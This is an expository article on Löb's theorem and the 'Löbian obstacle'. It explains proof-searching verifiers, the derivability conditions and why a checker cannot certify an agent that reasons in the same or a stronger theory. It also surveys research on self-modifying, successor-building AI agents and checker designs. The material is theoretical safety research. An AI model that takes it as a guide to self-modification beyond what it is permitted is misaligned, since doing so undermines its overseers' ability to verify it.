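# Löb's theorem and the verification of other agents' safety

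## What does Löb's theorem say about a program that searches for proofs?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about theories that can express facts about their own proofs. Martin Löb, a logician at the University of Leeds, published it in 1955. It says that such a theory can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for a sentence S only if it also proves S. The theorem matters for software that checks other software because a program that acts only on proofs has a formal theory built into it, and the theorem limits what that theory can prove about the program's own verdicts.

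Suppose a program, the *verifier*, runs a candidate program only after finding a proof that the candidate is safe. "Safe" could mean just that the candidate never writes to a file outside its own directory. The verifier goes through all possible proofs in order of length and starts the candidate when it reaches one whose last line is "this candidate never writes outside its directory". If there is no such proof, the search runs until somebody stops it.

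Whoever installs the verifier would like a guarantee that any candidate it proves safe really is safe. Since the verifier already searches for proofs, the obvious approach is to have it look for a proof of this guarantee.

### Proofs as numbers

The verifier needs a *theory* T, which here means a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must be a mechanical test for whether a statement is an axiom and another for whether a step follows the rules. With both tests, a machine can tell whether any given list of formulas is a proof. But if T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether T proves it. The verifier therefore has to search for a proof, and a long search that finds none does not establish that the candidate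 is dangerous.

The usual choice for T is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. A few axioms give the basic rules for "add one", addition and multiplication. The rest are induction axioms. For each formula, there is an axiom stating that if the formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a machine can easily recognise one. The results below carry over to any consistent theory that can reproduce PA's arithmetic and has mechanically recognisable axioms, such as ZFC, the set theory that suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

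PA's language describes only numbers, so programs and proofs must be encoded as numbers before PA can prove anything about them. Kurt Gödel introduced such an encoding in 1931 by giving every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number. Similarly, a text file today is a string of zeros and ones that can be read as one large number. The relation "x is the code of a T-proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between two numbers, and a formula built from addition, multiplication and logical signs can express it. This formula is very hard to read. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) builds one in Lean 4, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. The paper prints the part that defines exponentiation, and even this small part is full of nested brackets.

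Let □P stand for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a T-proof of P", with a subscript on the box to specify the theory where it matters. The claim that a candidate program c is safe can also be written in arithmetic, because a program's run is a sequence of states and states can be coded as numbers. Let Safe(c) stand for this claim, "for every n, c has not written outside its directory after n steps".

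□P is different from the statement that T proves P, though the two are easy to confuse. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, people assert "PA proves P" about PA from outside, whereas □P is a sentence of arithmetic that PA can use as a line in a proof. □P is true exactly when a T-proof of P exists, but the two statements have different consequences inside T, and Löb's theorem concerns that difference.

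T is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Let ⊥ be some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then the arithmetical sentence Con(T), which expresses that T is consistent, is simply ¬□⊥. *Soundness* is a stronger property: every sentence that T proves is true of the natural numbers. One would like a single sentence for this as well, but writing it down would take a formula that holds of the codes of true sentences and of nothing else, and Alfred Tarski showed that the language of arithmetic contains no such formula. What one can write is an infinite list, with one entry for each sentence P:

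□P → P

This list is called the *soundness schema*, or a reflection principle. The guarantee that the verifier's owner wants is the set of entries about safety, □Safe(c) → Safe(c) for each candidate c. These are all true if T is sound, and hardly anyone doubts that PA is sound.

### What T can prove about its own proofs

Three facts about □, the *derivability conditions*, carry the whole argument. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, a set of notes on Gödel's theorems, gives them in this form:

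- D1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- D2. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3. T proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because checking a finished proof is a finite computation, and T can reproduce any finite computation step by step. If a proof of P exists, T can run the check on its code number and prove that some number codes a proof of P. D2 holds because a proof of "if P then Q" followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of Q when Q is added as the last line, by modus ponens. T can prove that this construction always works.

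D3 states D1 inside T: T proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. D3 is the laborious condition to prove. Smith sketches a proof that uses sentences of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property". Induction on the complexity of these sentences shows that T proves ψ → □ψ for every ψ of this form. Since □P has this form, D3 is a special case. The argument uses induction inside T, and Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without the induction axioms, is too weak to prove the conditions.

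D1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not make P → □P a theorem of T for every P, which would amount to the claim that every truth has a proof.

The other ingredient is self-reference. No sentence of arithmetic contains the word "this", but Gödel found a substitute. Take a formula with a gap for a number, and plug the formula's own code number into the gap. Call the result the formula's diagonalization; computing its code from the code of the original is a mechanical job, so T can handle it. Now let A(x) be any property of codes, and let δ(x) be the formula "the diagonalization of formula number x has property A". Diagonalize δ itself, and call the resulting sentence D. By construction D is true exactly when the diagonalization of δ has property A. But the diagonalization of δ is D. So T proves

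D ↔ A(code of D)

and this works for every A. Logicians call it the diagonal lemma. It is tempting to read D as a sentence with the content "I have property A", and the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against taking that too literally. T proves that the two sides have the same truth value, and the lemma gives no more than that. The proof of Löb's theorem needs no more either.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

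Gödel had applied the lemma to "is not provable", which yields a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G. If T is consistent, it does not prove G. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to □H is provable. Gödel's argument doesn't answer this, because H could be true and provable without contradiction, and there is no obvious contradiction if it is false and unprovable. Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) settled the question for the standard formula. Löb had first aimed only to answer Henkin's question. An anonymous referee, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia was Henkin, suggested the more general theorem.

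**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □P → P. Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if x is provable, then P" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. The remaining twelve short lines follow Smith's version, with L for the self-referential sentence.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | the assumption |
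| 2 | L ↔ (□L → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | L → (□L → P) | one direction of line 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → P)) | D1 applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 5 and D2 again |
| 7 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → P | line 8 and the assumption, line 1 |
| 10 | L | line 9 and the other direction of line 2 |
| 11 | □L | D1 applied to line 10 |
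| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

The proof uses the assumption only in line 9. Everything up to line 8 holds for any P and shows that a proof of L could be turned into a proof of P. T normally cannot go from "P is provable" to P, but the assumption allows that step for this one P. Line 9 is then one side of the definition of L, so T proves L, and from L it proves P.

Löb ended his paper with a version of the proof in ordinary language. For any sentence A, let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then what B states holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is too. This argument leads to a paradox because it would make every sentence true. The formal proof follows the same steps with "provable" in place of "true", but it avoids the paradox. The ordinary-language argument can always go from "A is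 true" to A, while the corresponding step in the table needs line 1, which T has only for some sentences.

T proves the soundness schema's instance □P → P for exactly those sentences P that it already proves. If T proves P, then it trivially proves □P → P, since a conditional with a true consequent holds whatever its antecedent. Löb's theorem gives the converse, that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. This also answers Henkin's question, because T proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

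*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when the paper appeared. A mathematician then might have said, "I don't know whether the hypothesis is true, but if PA proves it, then it's true." Had PA proved that cautious conditional, it would also have proved the hypothesis, with no further number theory and even if the hypothesis were false.

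The argument can be formalized inside T, so T proves □(□P → P) → □P for every P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes GL (for Gödel and Löb), a small formal system with this sentence as its characteristic axiom. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL captures every general principle about □ that PA can prove and that can be written with only □ and the ordinary connectives, so no further principle of this kind could weaken Löb's theorem.

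### The case of a contradiction

When P is ⊥, the formula □P → P becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means that if T proves a contradiction, then the contradiction holds. Since a contradiction never holds, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The theorem concerns what T proves, but people can still have good grounds for believing that T is consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA using a principle of induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers. Many mathematicians find that principle convincing, although PA does not prove it, by Gödel's theorem.

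Proof assistants have also checked both theorems. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean development contains Löb's theorem, its formalized version and both of Gödel's theorems, along with the tedious proof that a concrete provability formula satisfies D1 to D3. They finished the incompleteness theorems in September 2024 without AI-generated code. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) presents a proof of the second theorem in the proof assistant Agda, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote from 1963 lecture notes containing several typos and gaps. These checks rule out the possibility that the limit rests on a mistake in someone's reasoning.

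For the modest kind of safety, adding Con(T) to T would give the verifier's owner every entry □Safe(c) → Safe(c). Suppose Safe(c) is false. Then the candidate writes outside its directory at some step n, and T can prove ¬Safe(c) by reproducing the run up to that step. If T also proved Safe(c), it would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it never proves a false claim of the form "this program never does X". T can carry out this argument itself, so Con(T) is the only extra assumption the owner needs.

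A consistent theory can still prove false claims that a program will eventually do something. Let T′ be PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is T′, because a contradiction in T′ would amount to a PA-proof of Con(PA). Yet T′ proves that a search through all PA-proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 will eventually succeed, which is false. A verifier built on T′ could therefore approve a program because T′ proves that it shuts itself down, even though the program runs forever. To rule out such errors, the owner needs the verifier's theory to be sound, at least for existence claims.

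Kreisel's warning about the choice of formula also applies here. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a stricter notion of proof, in which a proof of P counts only if no proof with a smaller code number establishes the negation of P. If T is consistent, the same sentences pass as before, but T now proves that 0 = 1 never passes. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code m, so a qualifying proof of 0 = 1 would need a code no larger than m, and T can rule out each of those codes. However, Rosser's notion fails at least one of the derivability conditions, so the usual reasoning about provability in T does not carry over. As a result, a proof that the verifier never accepts 0 = 1 is no longer a proof that it never accepts a false safety claim.

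### The search that halts

The theorem has a direct reading in terms of programs. Let Search(P) be the program that goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, tests each for being the code of a T-proof of P, and halts when one passes. The sentence "Search(P) halts" is □P under another description, and T proves the two equivalent. So Löb's theorem becomes:

If T proves "if Search(P) halts, then P", then Search(P) halts.

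Someone who has a T-proof of the conditional can run the program and know that its search will end, without knowing what the proof of P looks like.

Henkin's question can be turned into a program H that searches for a T-proof that H halts, and halts as soon as it finds one. (A program can obtain its own source code by the same trick that gives sentences self-reference.) H halts, although its definition also seems consistent with it running for ever because no such proof exists. T can prove from the source code that if there is a proof that H halts, then H halts. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that H halts, and the search finds a proof.

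The first program illustrates Löb's theorem, and a similar program, G, illustrates Gödel's. G searches for a T-proof that G *never* halts, and halts if it finds one. If it found one, T would prove both that G never halts and, by reproducing the run, that G halts. So if T is consistent, G runs for ever, and T cannot prove that it does.

T proves the guarantee □Safe(c) → Safe(c) only for candidates whose safety it also proves, so the verifier never has the guarantee when it would be useful. Switching to a theory that proves all its own guarantees would be worse. By Löb's theorem, such a theory proves Safe(c) for every c, including a program whose only function is to wipe the disk, and the verifier would run that program.

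The last one is about refusals. Since everything follows from a contradiction, T proves □⊥ → □Q for every sentence Q, and therefore also the contrapositive, ¬□Q → Con(T). As Smith points out, it follows that a consistent T never proves that a sentence is unprovable. In the case of the disk-wiping program w, T may well refute Safe(w) by reproducing the run in which w does the damage. Even so, T does not prove "the verifier will never find a proof of Safe(w)", so it cannot rule out that the verifier will approve a program that T proves to be dangerous.

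Real searches stop after a while, so let □ₖP mean that P has a T-proof of at most k symbols. For any fixed k and P, T does prove □ₖP → P, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs, which can be checked one by one in T. But the obvious proof has an entry for each candidate, so its length grows exponentially with k. A form of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs must be short. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to statements φ[k] that mention the limit k. If T proves, for all k above some bound, that □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k], then for every large enough k the statement φ[k] has a T-proof of at most k symbols. A version of H that stops after proofs of k symbols therefore still succeeds if k is large enough. It is hard to say how large k must be. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of P can be than the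 proof of □P → P, and notes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

### One proof at a time

T can still use a specific proof. For any particular number t and sentence P, T proves "if t codes a proof of P, then P". If t does code a proof of P, then T proves P, and the conditional follows. If it does not, T proves that it does not, and the conditional again follows. Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) calls this explicit reflection and credits Gödel with suggesting in 1938 that PA proves it. Taking P to be ⊥ gives a separate theorem for each number: PA proves that 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, that 1 does not, and so on.

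Unlike these, the sentence □P → P is a statement about all proofs of P: for *every* x, if x codes a proof of P, then P. T proves each instance, but it proves the general statement only if it proves P. The proof of each instance consists largely of checking one number, and no finite proof can contain infinitely many checks. There are also structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain elements beyond the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, one of the extra elements satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". That element corresponds to no proof that anyone could write down, but PA's axioms do not exclude it.

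T can prove something very close to the general statement. The two-case argument for explicit reflection is simple enough to formalize in T, so T proves "for every x, it is provable that if x codes a proof of P, then P". This differs from the general statement only in the words "it is provable that", and removing them would require an instance of the soundness schema.

Artemov thinks that logicians have misread this situation for nearly a century. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) expresses what David Hilbert meant by consistency, which was a claim about each concrete derivation. He offers a two-part proof of that claim. A computable function produces, for each number n, a PA-proof that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, and another PA-proof shows that the function always succeeds. He concludes that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The argument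 may well be right about Hilbert, but it helps the verifier less than Artemov suggests. His result has the form just described, with "it is provable that" still in place, so a program that has to derive the general sentence before it acts still faces the same obstacle.

A verifier that already has a proof of Safe(c) can check it and conclude Safe(c) in T without using the soundness schema. It needs the general sentence when it must decide now about proofs that will be found later. Each of those proofs will be valid in T, but T cannot prove in advance that all their conclusions are true. A verifier has to make this kind of decision whenever the candidate is itself a program that acts on proofs, because most of the proofs the candidate will act on do not exist yet.

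## Why can a checker not certify an agent that reasons as it does?

Suppose a company runs an approval program, A, on everything its staff want to install. A searches for proofs in T and approves an item x exactly when it finds a T-proof of Safe(x). Before relying on A, the company wants to check A as well, so it gives A's source code to a second verifier that also works in T. A is now the *checked agent*, and the second verifier looks for a T-proof of this guarantee:

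For every x, if A approves x, then Safe(x).

Part of the job is easy. T can prove from the source code that A goes through every possible proof, tests each one correctly, and approves x only when a proof of Safe(x) has passed. So for each x, T proves that "A approves x" is equivalent to □Safe(x). If T also proved the guarantee, it would prove

□Safe(x) → Safe(x)

for every item x, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every item safe. One of the items is w, the disk-wiping program, which T can prove unsafe. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove the guarantee, and the second verifier searches for ever.

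A has no bug, and if T is sound, everything A approves is safe, so the guarantee is true. The second verifier can establish in full detail how A works, but it cannot infer "x is safe" from "x has a T-proof of safety".

Leaving w off the list of items does not help. For any finite list, T proves the guarantee only if it already proves every item safe, and then A has nothing to filter out. Limiting the length of A's proofs would make the guarantee provable, but the obvious way to prove it is to run all of A's checks in advance.

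The same obstacle arises if A uses a stronger theory U, which has all of T's axioms and some more. T can prove that any T-proof is also a U-proof, so a guarantee about U's proofs would give T the same guarantee about its own. In *Löbstacle*, Sevilla Molina gives the example of an agent D1 that wants to add axioms to its knowledge base and become D2. D1 should first make sure that the new axioms do not contradict the old ones. But D1 can prove that if D2 is consistent, D1 is too, because D2 proves everything that D1 proves. If D1 could prove that D2 is consistent, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

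A verifier cannot use sound reasoning to certify an agent that reasons in the verifier's own theory or a stronger one. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

### Parent and offspring

The name "Löbian obstacle" comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper is about an AI that rewrites its own code or builds successors. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced a draft, Yudkowsky explained the reason for using proofs. Testing leaves some chance of a fatal error at each rewrite, and these chances add up over many rewrites. With an independent risk of one in a thousand per rewrite, an agent has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites. The steps of a proof carry no such separate risk if the axioms are true.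 Yudkowsky also concedes in the post that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

In the model, a parent agent A₁ is considering whether to build an offspring A₀. Both have the same goal G, for instance that a reservoir never overflows, and both perform an act only if they have a T-proof that it achieves G. (The paper also allows acts that provably make no difference to anything that matters, but we can ignore these here.) T now has to include a description of the agents' surroundings as well as arithmetic.

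Building A₀ is an act, so A₁ needs a T-proof that building A₀ achieves G. The natural argument has six steps, arranged roughly as in Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Here b stands for any act open to A₀, and "b → G" means "if A₀ performs b, then G".

| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A₁ builds A₀, then A₀ performs some act b | A₀'s design |
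| 2 | If A₀ performs b, then □(b → G) | A₀'s code |
| 3 | □(b → G) → (b → G) | soundness schema |
| 4 | If A₀ performs b, then b → G | steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If A₀ performs b, then G | step 4 |
| 6 | If A₁ builds A₀, then G | steps 1 and 5 |

Step 1 is an assumption about the case. As Weaver points out, it may be trivial if there is a slow, brute-force way of achieving G and A₀ is meant to look for a faster one. A₁ establishes step 2 by inspecting the code and finding that the program sends a command to the motors only after a valid proof has gone through the checker. Steps 4 to 6 are elementary logic.

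Only step 3 fails. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a given act only if T proves that the act achieves G. If T proved step 3 for every act, it would also prove that every act, including opening all the inlets during a flood, achieves G, and the rule would allow both agents to do anything. A₁ can therefore prove that A₀ will act only on valid proofs in A₁'s own theory, but not that A₀ will achieve G.

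The same holds when the agent reasons about expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts, an intelligent but untrusted *suggester* and a simple checker. The suggester proposes an act, together with a T-proof that the act's expected utility is at least that of a default act, such as doing nothing. If the checker finds the proof valid, the agent performs the proposed act. Otherwise it performs the default.

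The agent's builders trust it because it takes either the default act or an act that T proves is at least as good. If T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than the default. Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a new version of the same design, whose default is at least as good as the old one. The agent can't justify the new version with its builders' argument, because that argument assumes T's theorems are true, and this premise is not available inside T. If the designers add the premise as an axiom, T proves that every possible act is at least as good as the new default. For example, if the default is to do nothing, T proves that nothing the new version could do would be worse than doing nothing.

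The same problem affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester and checker whose default is to carry on as the same machine. It cannot show that a new machine with the same theory would reason soundly. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. In an inconsistent theory every claim has a proof, so if the machine carried on as it was, its suggester might happen to produce a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy.

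*A simple model of the loebstacle* gives a small example of how an agent can lose out because of this. Agents in a line, numbered from 0, take turns to choose between Continue, Quit and Explode. Quit and Explode end the game, with payoffs of 0 and −10 respectively. If agent n continues, it gets 2⁻ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's choice, so agent 0 gets 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 if everyone continues. Each agent has a list of actions paired with payoffs. It goes through the list from the highest payoff down and takes the first action for which PA proves a payoff at least that high.

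Suppose the next agent's list starts with Explode at some payoff above −10. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that exploding pays that much, so the next agent moves down its list and never explodes. If PA were inconsistent, the first test would succeed and the next agent would explode. PA cannot rule this out, so the current agent cannot prove that continuing pays more than −9, but it can prove that quitting pays 0. As long as its list includes some payoff above −9 and no higher than 0, it quits and loses the gains from continuing.

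The failure depends on the order of the list. If every agent first tests Continue, at a payoff slightly below the true one, then Löb's theorem implies that they all continue. Suppose PA proves that all the agents continue. Then it also proves that continuing yields at least the payoff being tested, so each agent's first test succeeds and they all continue. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if there is a proof that all the agents continue, then they do", and by Löb's theorem it proves that they continue. But a single Explode placed before the right entry for Continue breaks the argument.

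The same obstacle arises for beliefs as well as formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies Löb's argument with □ standing for what an agent knows or believes. The argument applies to an agent that draws the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and can form a self-referential sentence like L in Löb's proof. If such an agent believes "if I believe P, then P", it ends up believing P. Humans can reason about self-referential sentences, and according to the paper, any advanced artificial agent can be expected to as well, so a logic meant for such agents has to weaken one of the other conditions.

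### Where the need for step 3 comes from

A₁ needs step 3 because it knows only that A₀ will have *some* proof. If A₀ had already decided to open valve 7 and had sent A₁ its proof that this achieves G, A₁ could check that proof and use its conclusion without the soundness schema. A parent that could simulate A₀ and see it choose valve 7 would be in much the same position, because it could look for its own proof that opening valve 7 achieves G.

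But such a parent has little use for an offspring. The *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor, because an agent that could predict the successor's acts in detail would already be as smart. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they would have been as good at chess as it was. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play to win.

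In the formal model, the principle restricts what the parent may prove. A₁ may prove things about *every* act that A₀ could perform, as in step 2, but its argument may not depend on knowing which act A₀ will choose. The principle is also why the model uses proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, says that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the Vingean principle. It calls formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning, but says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

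The obstacle also depends on the offspring being like its parent. If A₀ were a thermostat, A₁ could prove directly that it works. If A₀ used a sufficiently weaker theory, A₁ might be able to prove that theory sound, though a chain of ever weaker successors has its own problems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to be able to approve successors built like itself, which approve successors built like themselves, and so on without limit. They call this *tiling*, after the repeating pattern on a floor. The demand is modest in one sense, because leaving its own code alone can be treated as a special case of building a successor, and an agent cannot approve doing so if it cannot approve its own design. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, has since extended the idea from proof-based agents to agents that maximize expected utility, and asks which of their properties persist as they modify themselves.

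*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy version of the problem in which tiling fails. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. A program is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor that those successors accept does too, and so on. For simplicity, each program can find out whether any given sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA).

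A program can easily win by saying yes to chocolate and refusing all successors. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself, but it will then reject a copy with a renamed variable. A more flexible program, C, says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, C is a winner because all the successors it accepts are winners, but C does not accept itself.

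Suppose PA proved that C is a winner. Every successor of a winner is a winner, so PA would also prove, for each Y, that if PA proves Y is a winner, then Y is a winner. Now let Y be a program that says no to chocolate. PA proves that this Y is not a winner, so PA would also prove that PA does not prove Y is a winner. But if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. PA therefore cannot prove that C is a winner, and C turns down its own design. C does accept a much more rigid successor, the program that only accepts exact copies of itself, because PA can easily prove that an endless line of identical programs all say yes to chocolate.

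The last requirement is that the agent judges building another agent by the same rule as any other act. Without it, A₁ could use two rules. For an act in the outside world, it would still need a proof that the act achieves G. For a change to its own code, it would only need a proof that the new code follows the same two rules. Step 2 already provides the kind of proof the second rule requires. The obstacle disappears because A₁ never has to show that A₀'s conclusions are true.

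Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object to this solution. Their *naturalistic principle* is that an agent should treat itself as part of the world, with no fixed boundary between its mind and everything else. Installing an extra processor both acts on the physical world and changes the agent's mind, so it is unclear which of the two rules should apply. The agent could also easily get around a ban on certain internal changes by building an external device to make them. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system might eventually spread over many computers, with no single part that counts as "the agent".

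People verify programs every day without proving that any theory is sound. They reason about what the code does, showing for example that a loop ends because a counter goes down by one on each pass. Some changes to an agent's code can be verified the same way. Suppose an agent considers replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same output. If its rule only requires that a change be no worse than leaving the code alone, it can approve the change by proving that the old and new versions always choose the same acts. This proof is not enough under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule, because the agent must prove that the new version achieves G, and it could not prove that about the old version either.

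The obstacle matters most for changes that nobody can check in this way. The designers of an early system cannot trace the code of its millionth successor, which may use design principles they don't know. Almost the only argument they could give is that each version approves only safe successors, so the millionth is safe if the first one is. To make the same argument about its own descendants, the early system would have to trust conclusions that a later system proves, as in step 3. How much the obstacle matters in practice therefore depends on whether self-improving systems will need general arguments of this kind or can manage with changes that they check piece by piece, which the toy models do not settle.

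### A machine and its assistant

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, showed that similar difficulties arise without self-modification. In a paper he presented at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013), a machine M reasons in a theory, here called T, and has permission to take a specific action once it has proved a specific sentence P. Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M seems to have every reason to act but lacks permission.

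**Naturalistic trust.** M builds an assistant, M′, to prove theorems for it. M′ also uses T, and M can prove that M′ makes no mistakes. When M′ reports that it has proved P, M can conclude □P, but not P. M therefore cannot act on P until it gets the proof from M′ and checks every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

**Reflective trust.** In this case M reasons alone, without an assistant. It finds a short proof of □P, the statement that its own theory proves P, and perhaps even an algorithm that provably generates a proof of P. But the proof of P is too long for M ever to write out. M knows that its theory proves P but is still not permitted to act on P.

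Both of these are easily fixed by permitting M to act on a proof of □P as well as on a proof of P. T still cannot prove □P → P, but M no longer needs that proof. The fix does not work for the other two.

Suppose the condition for acting is a statement about all numbers, "for every n, P(n)". M might prove that each instance is provable, "for every n, □P(n)", without being able to prove the general statement. In the hydra game, a natural example from mathematics, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new branches after each cut. For each height, PA proves that the player eventually wins against any hydra of that height, and PA can also prove that all these proofs exist. But it does not prove that the player wins against hydras of every height. Permission to act on □(for every n, P(n)) does not help M, because M has a separate proof for each number and no single proof of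 the general statement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could be designed to avoid this. Such a theory would be *reflectively coherent*, meaning that whenever it proves "for every n, □P(n)", it also proves "for every n, P(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory is reflectively coherent if it can do PA's arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

1. Let P(n) be the statement "n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1".
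2. Reason inside T about an arbitrary number n. Suppose first that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A finite computation confirms this, and T can reproduce the computation, so □P(n).
3. Suppose instead that n does code a proof of 0 = 1. Then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). So □P(n) again.
4. T therefore proves "for every n, □P(n)".
5. If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove "for every n, P(n)". That is Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent T does not prove it.

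Step 3 is valid, though it may look like cheating because it shows that P(n) is provable in exactly the case where P(n) is false. It also explains why "every instance is provable" is weaker than it sounds: T cannot rule out that the instances are provable only because everything is provable. In the puzzle about the astronomically long proof, more computing power would in principle be enough, but here M may be unable to reach the conclusion however long it works.

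**Disjunctive trust.** Suppose M has permission to act on P or on □P, but has proved only "P or □P". Either half would justify acting, since P is true if it is provable. But M has proved neither half, so it does not have permission. Weaver credits this version of the puzzle to Cameron Freer. Con(T) is again an example. T proves "Con(T) or □Con(T)", because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). But if T is sound, it does not prove Con(T), □Con(T), or Con(T) with more boxes in front.

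It would be unsafe to let M ignore the boxes and act whenever it proves a theorem that becomes P once all the boxes are removed. In Weaver's counterexample, PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent, or □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1). Without the boxes this becomes Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which means that PA is inconsistent. A machine that ignored boxes would therefore treat a true theorem as permission to act on a false statement. Adding a new truth predicate to T does not solve the problem either, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory. Weaver's own proposal changes both the logic and the rule for permission.

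In all four puzzles, M is deciding about one act, based on something it has already proved. A₁ has a harder task, because it has to approve in advance every judgement that A₀ will ever make about what to do. Weaver therefore suggests letting the second agent think but not act. It would send its results back to M, which would handle them one at a time, as it does with reports from M′. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own source code it may change.

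## How much stronger must the verifier be?

The Löbian obstacle stops a verifier whose theory is the same as or weaker than the checked agent's. An obvious remedy is a stronger verifier, meaning one whose theory proves more. Löb's theorem concerns only what the theory proves, not how fast the verifier computes or how intelligent it is.

A supercomputer searching for PA-proofs would find any given proof much sooner than a wristwatch would, but with unlimited time and memory both would find exactly the same theorems. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is not among them. Greater intelligence doesn't add theorems either. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the checker determines what counts as a proof, however intelligent the suggester is. An intelligent machine that accepted Con(PA) as a new axiom could prove more, but only because it had changed its theory.

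Löb's theorem therefore allows a slow, simple verifier with a strong theory to certify a highly intelligent agent with a weaker theory. Certification also requires proving from the agent's code that the agent acts only on valid proofs. Speed and intelligence matter here, because that proof may be very hard to find for a large program.

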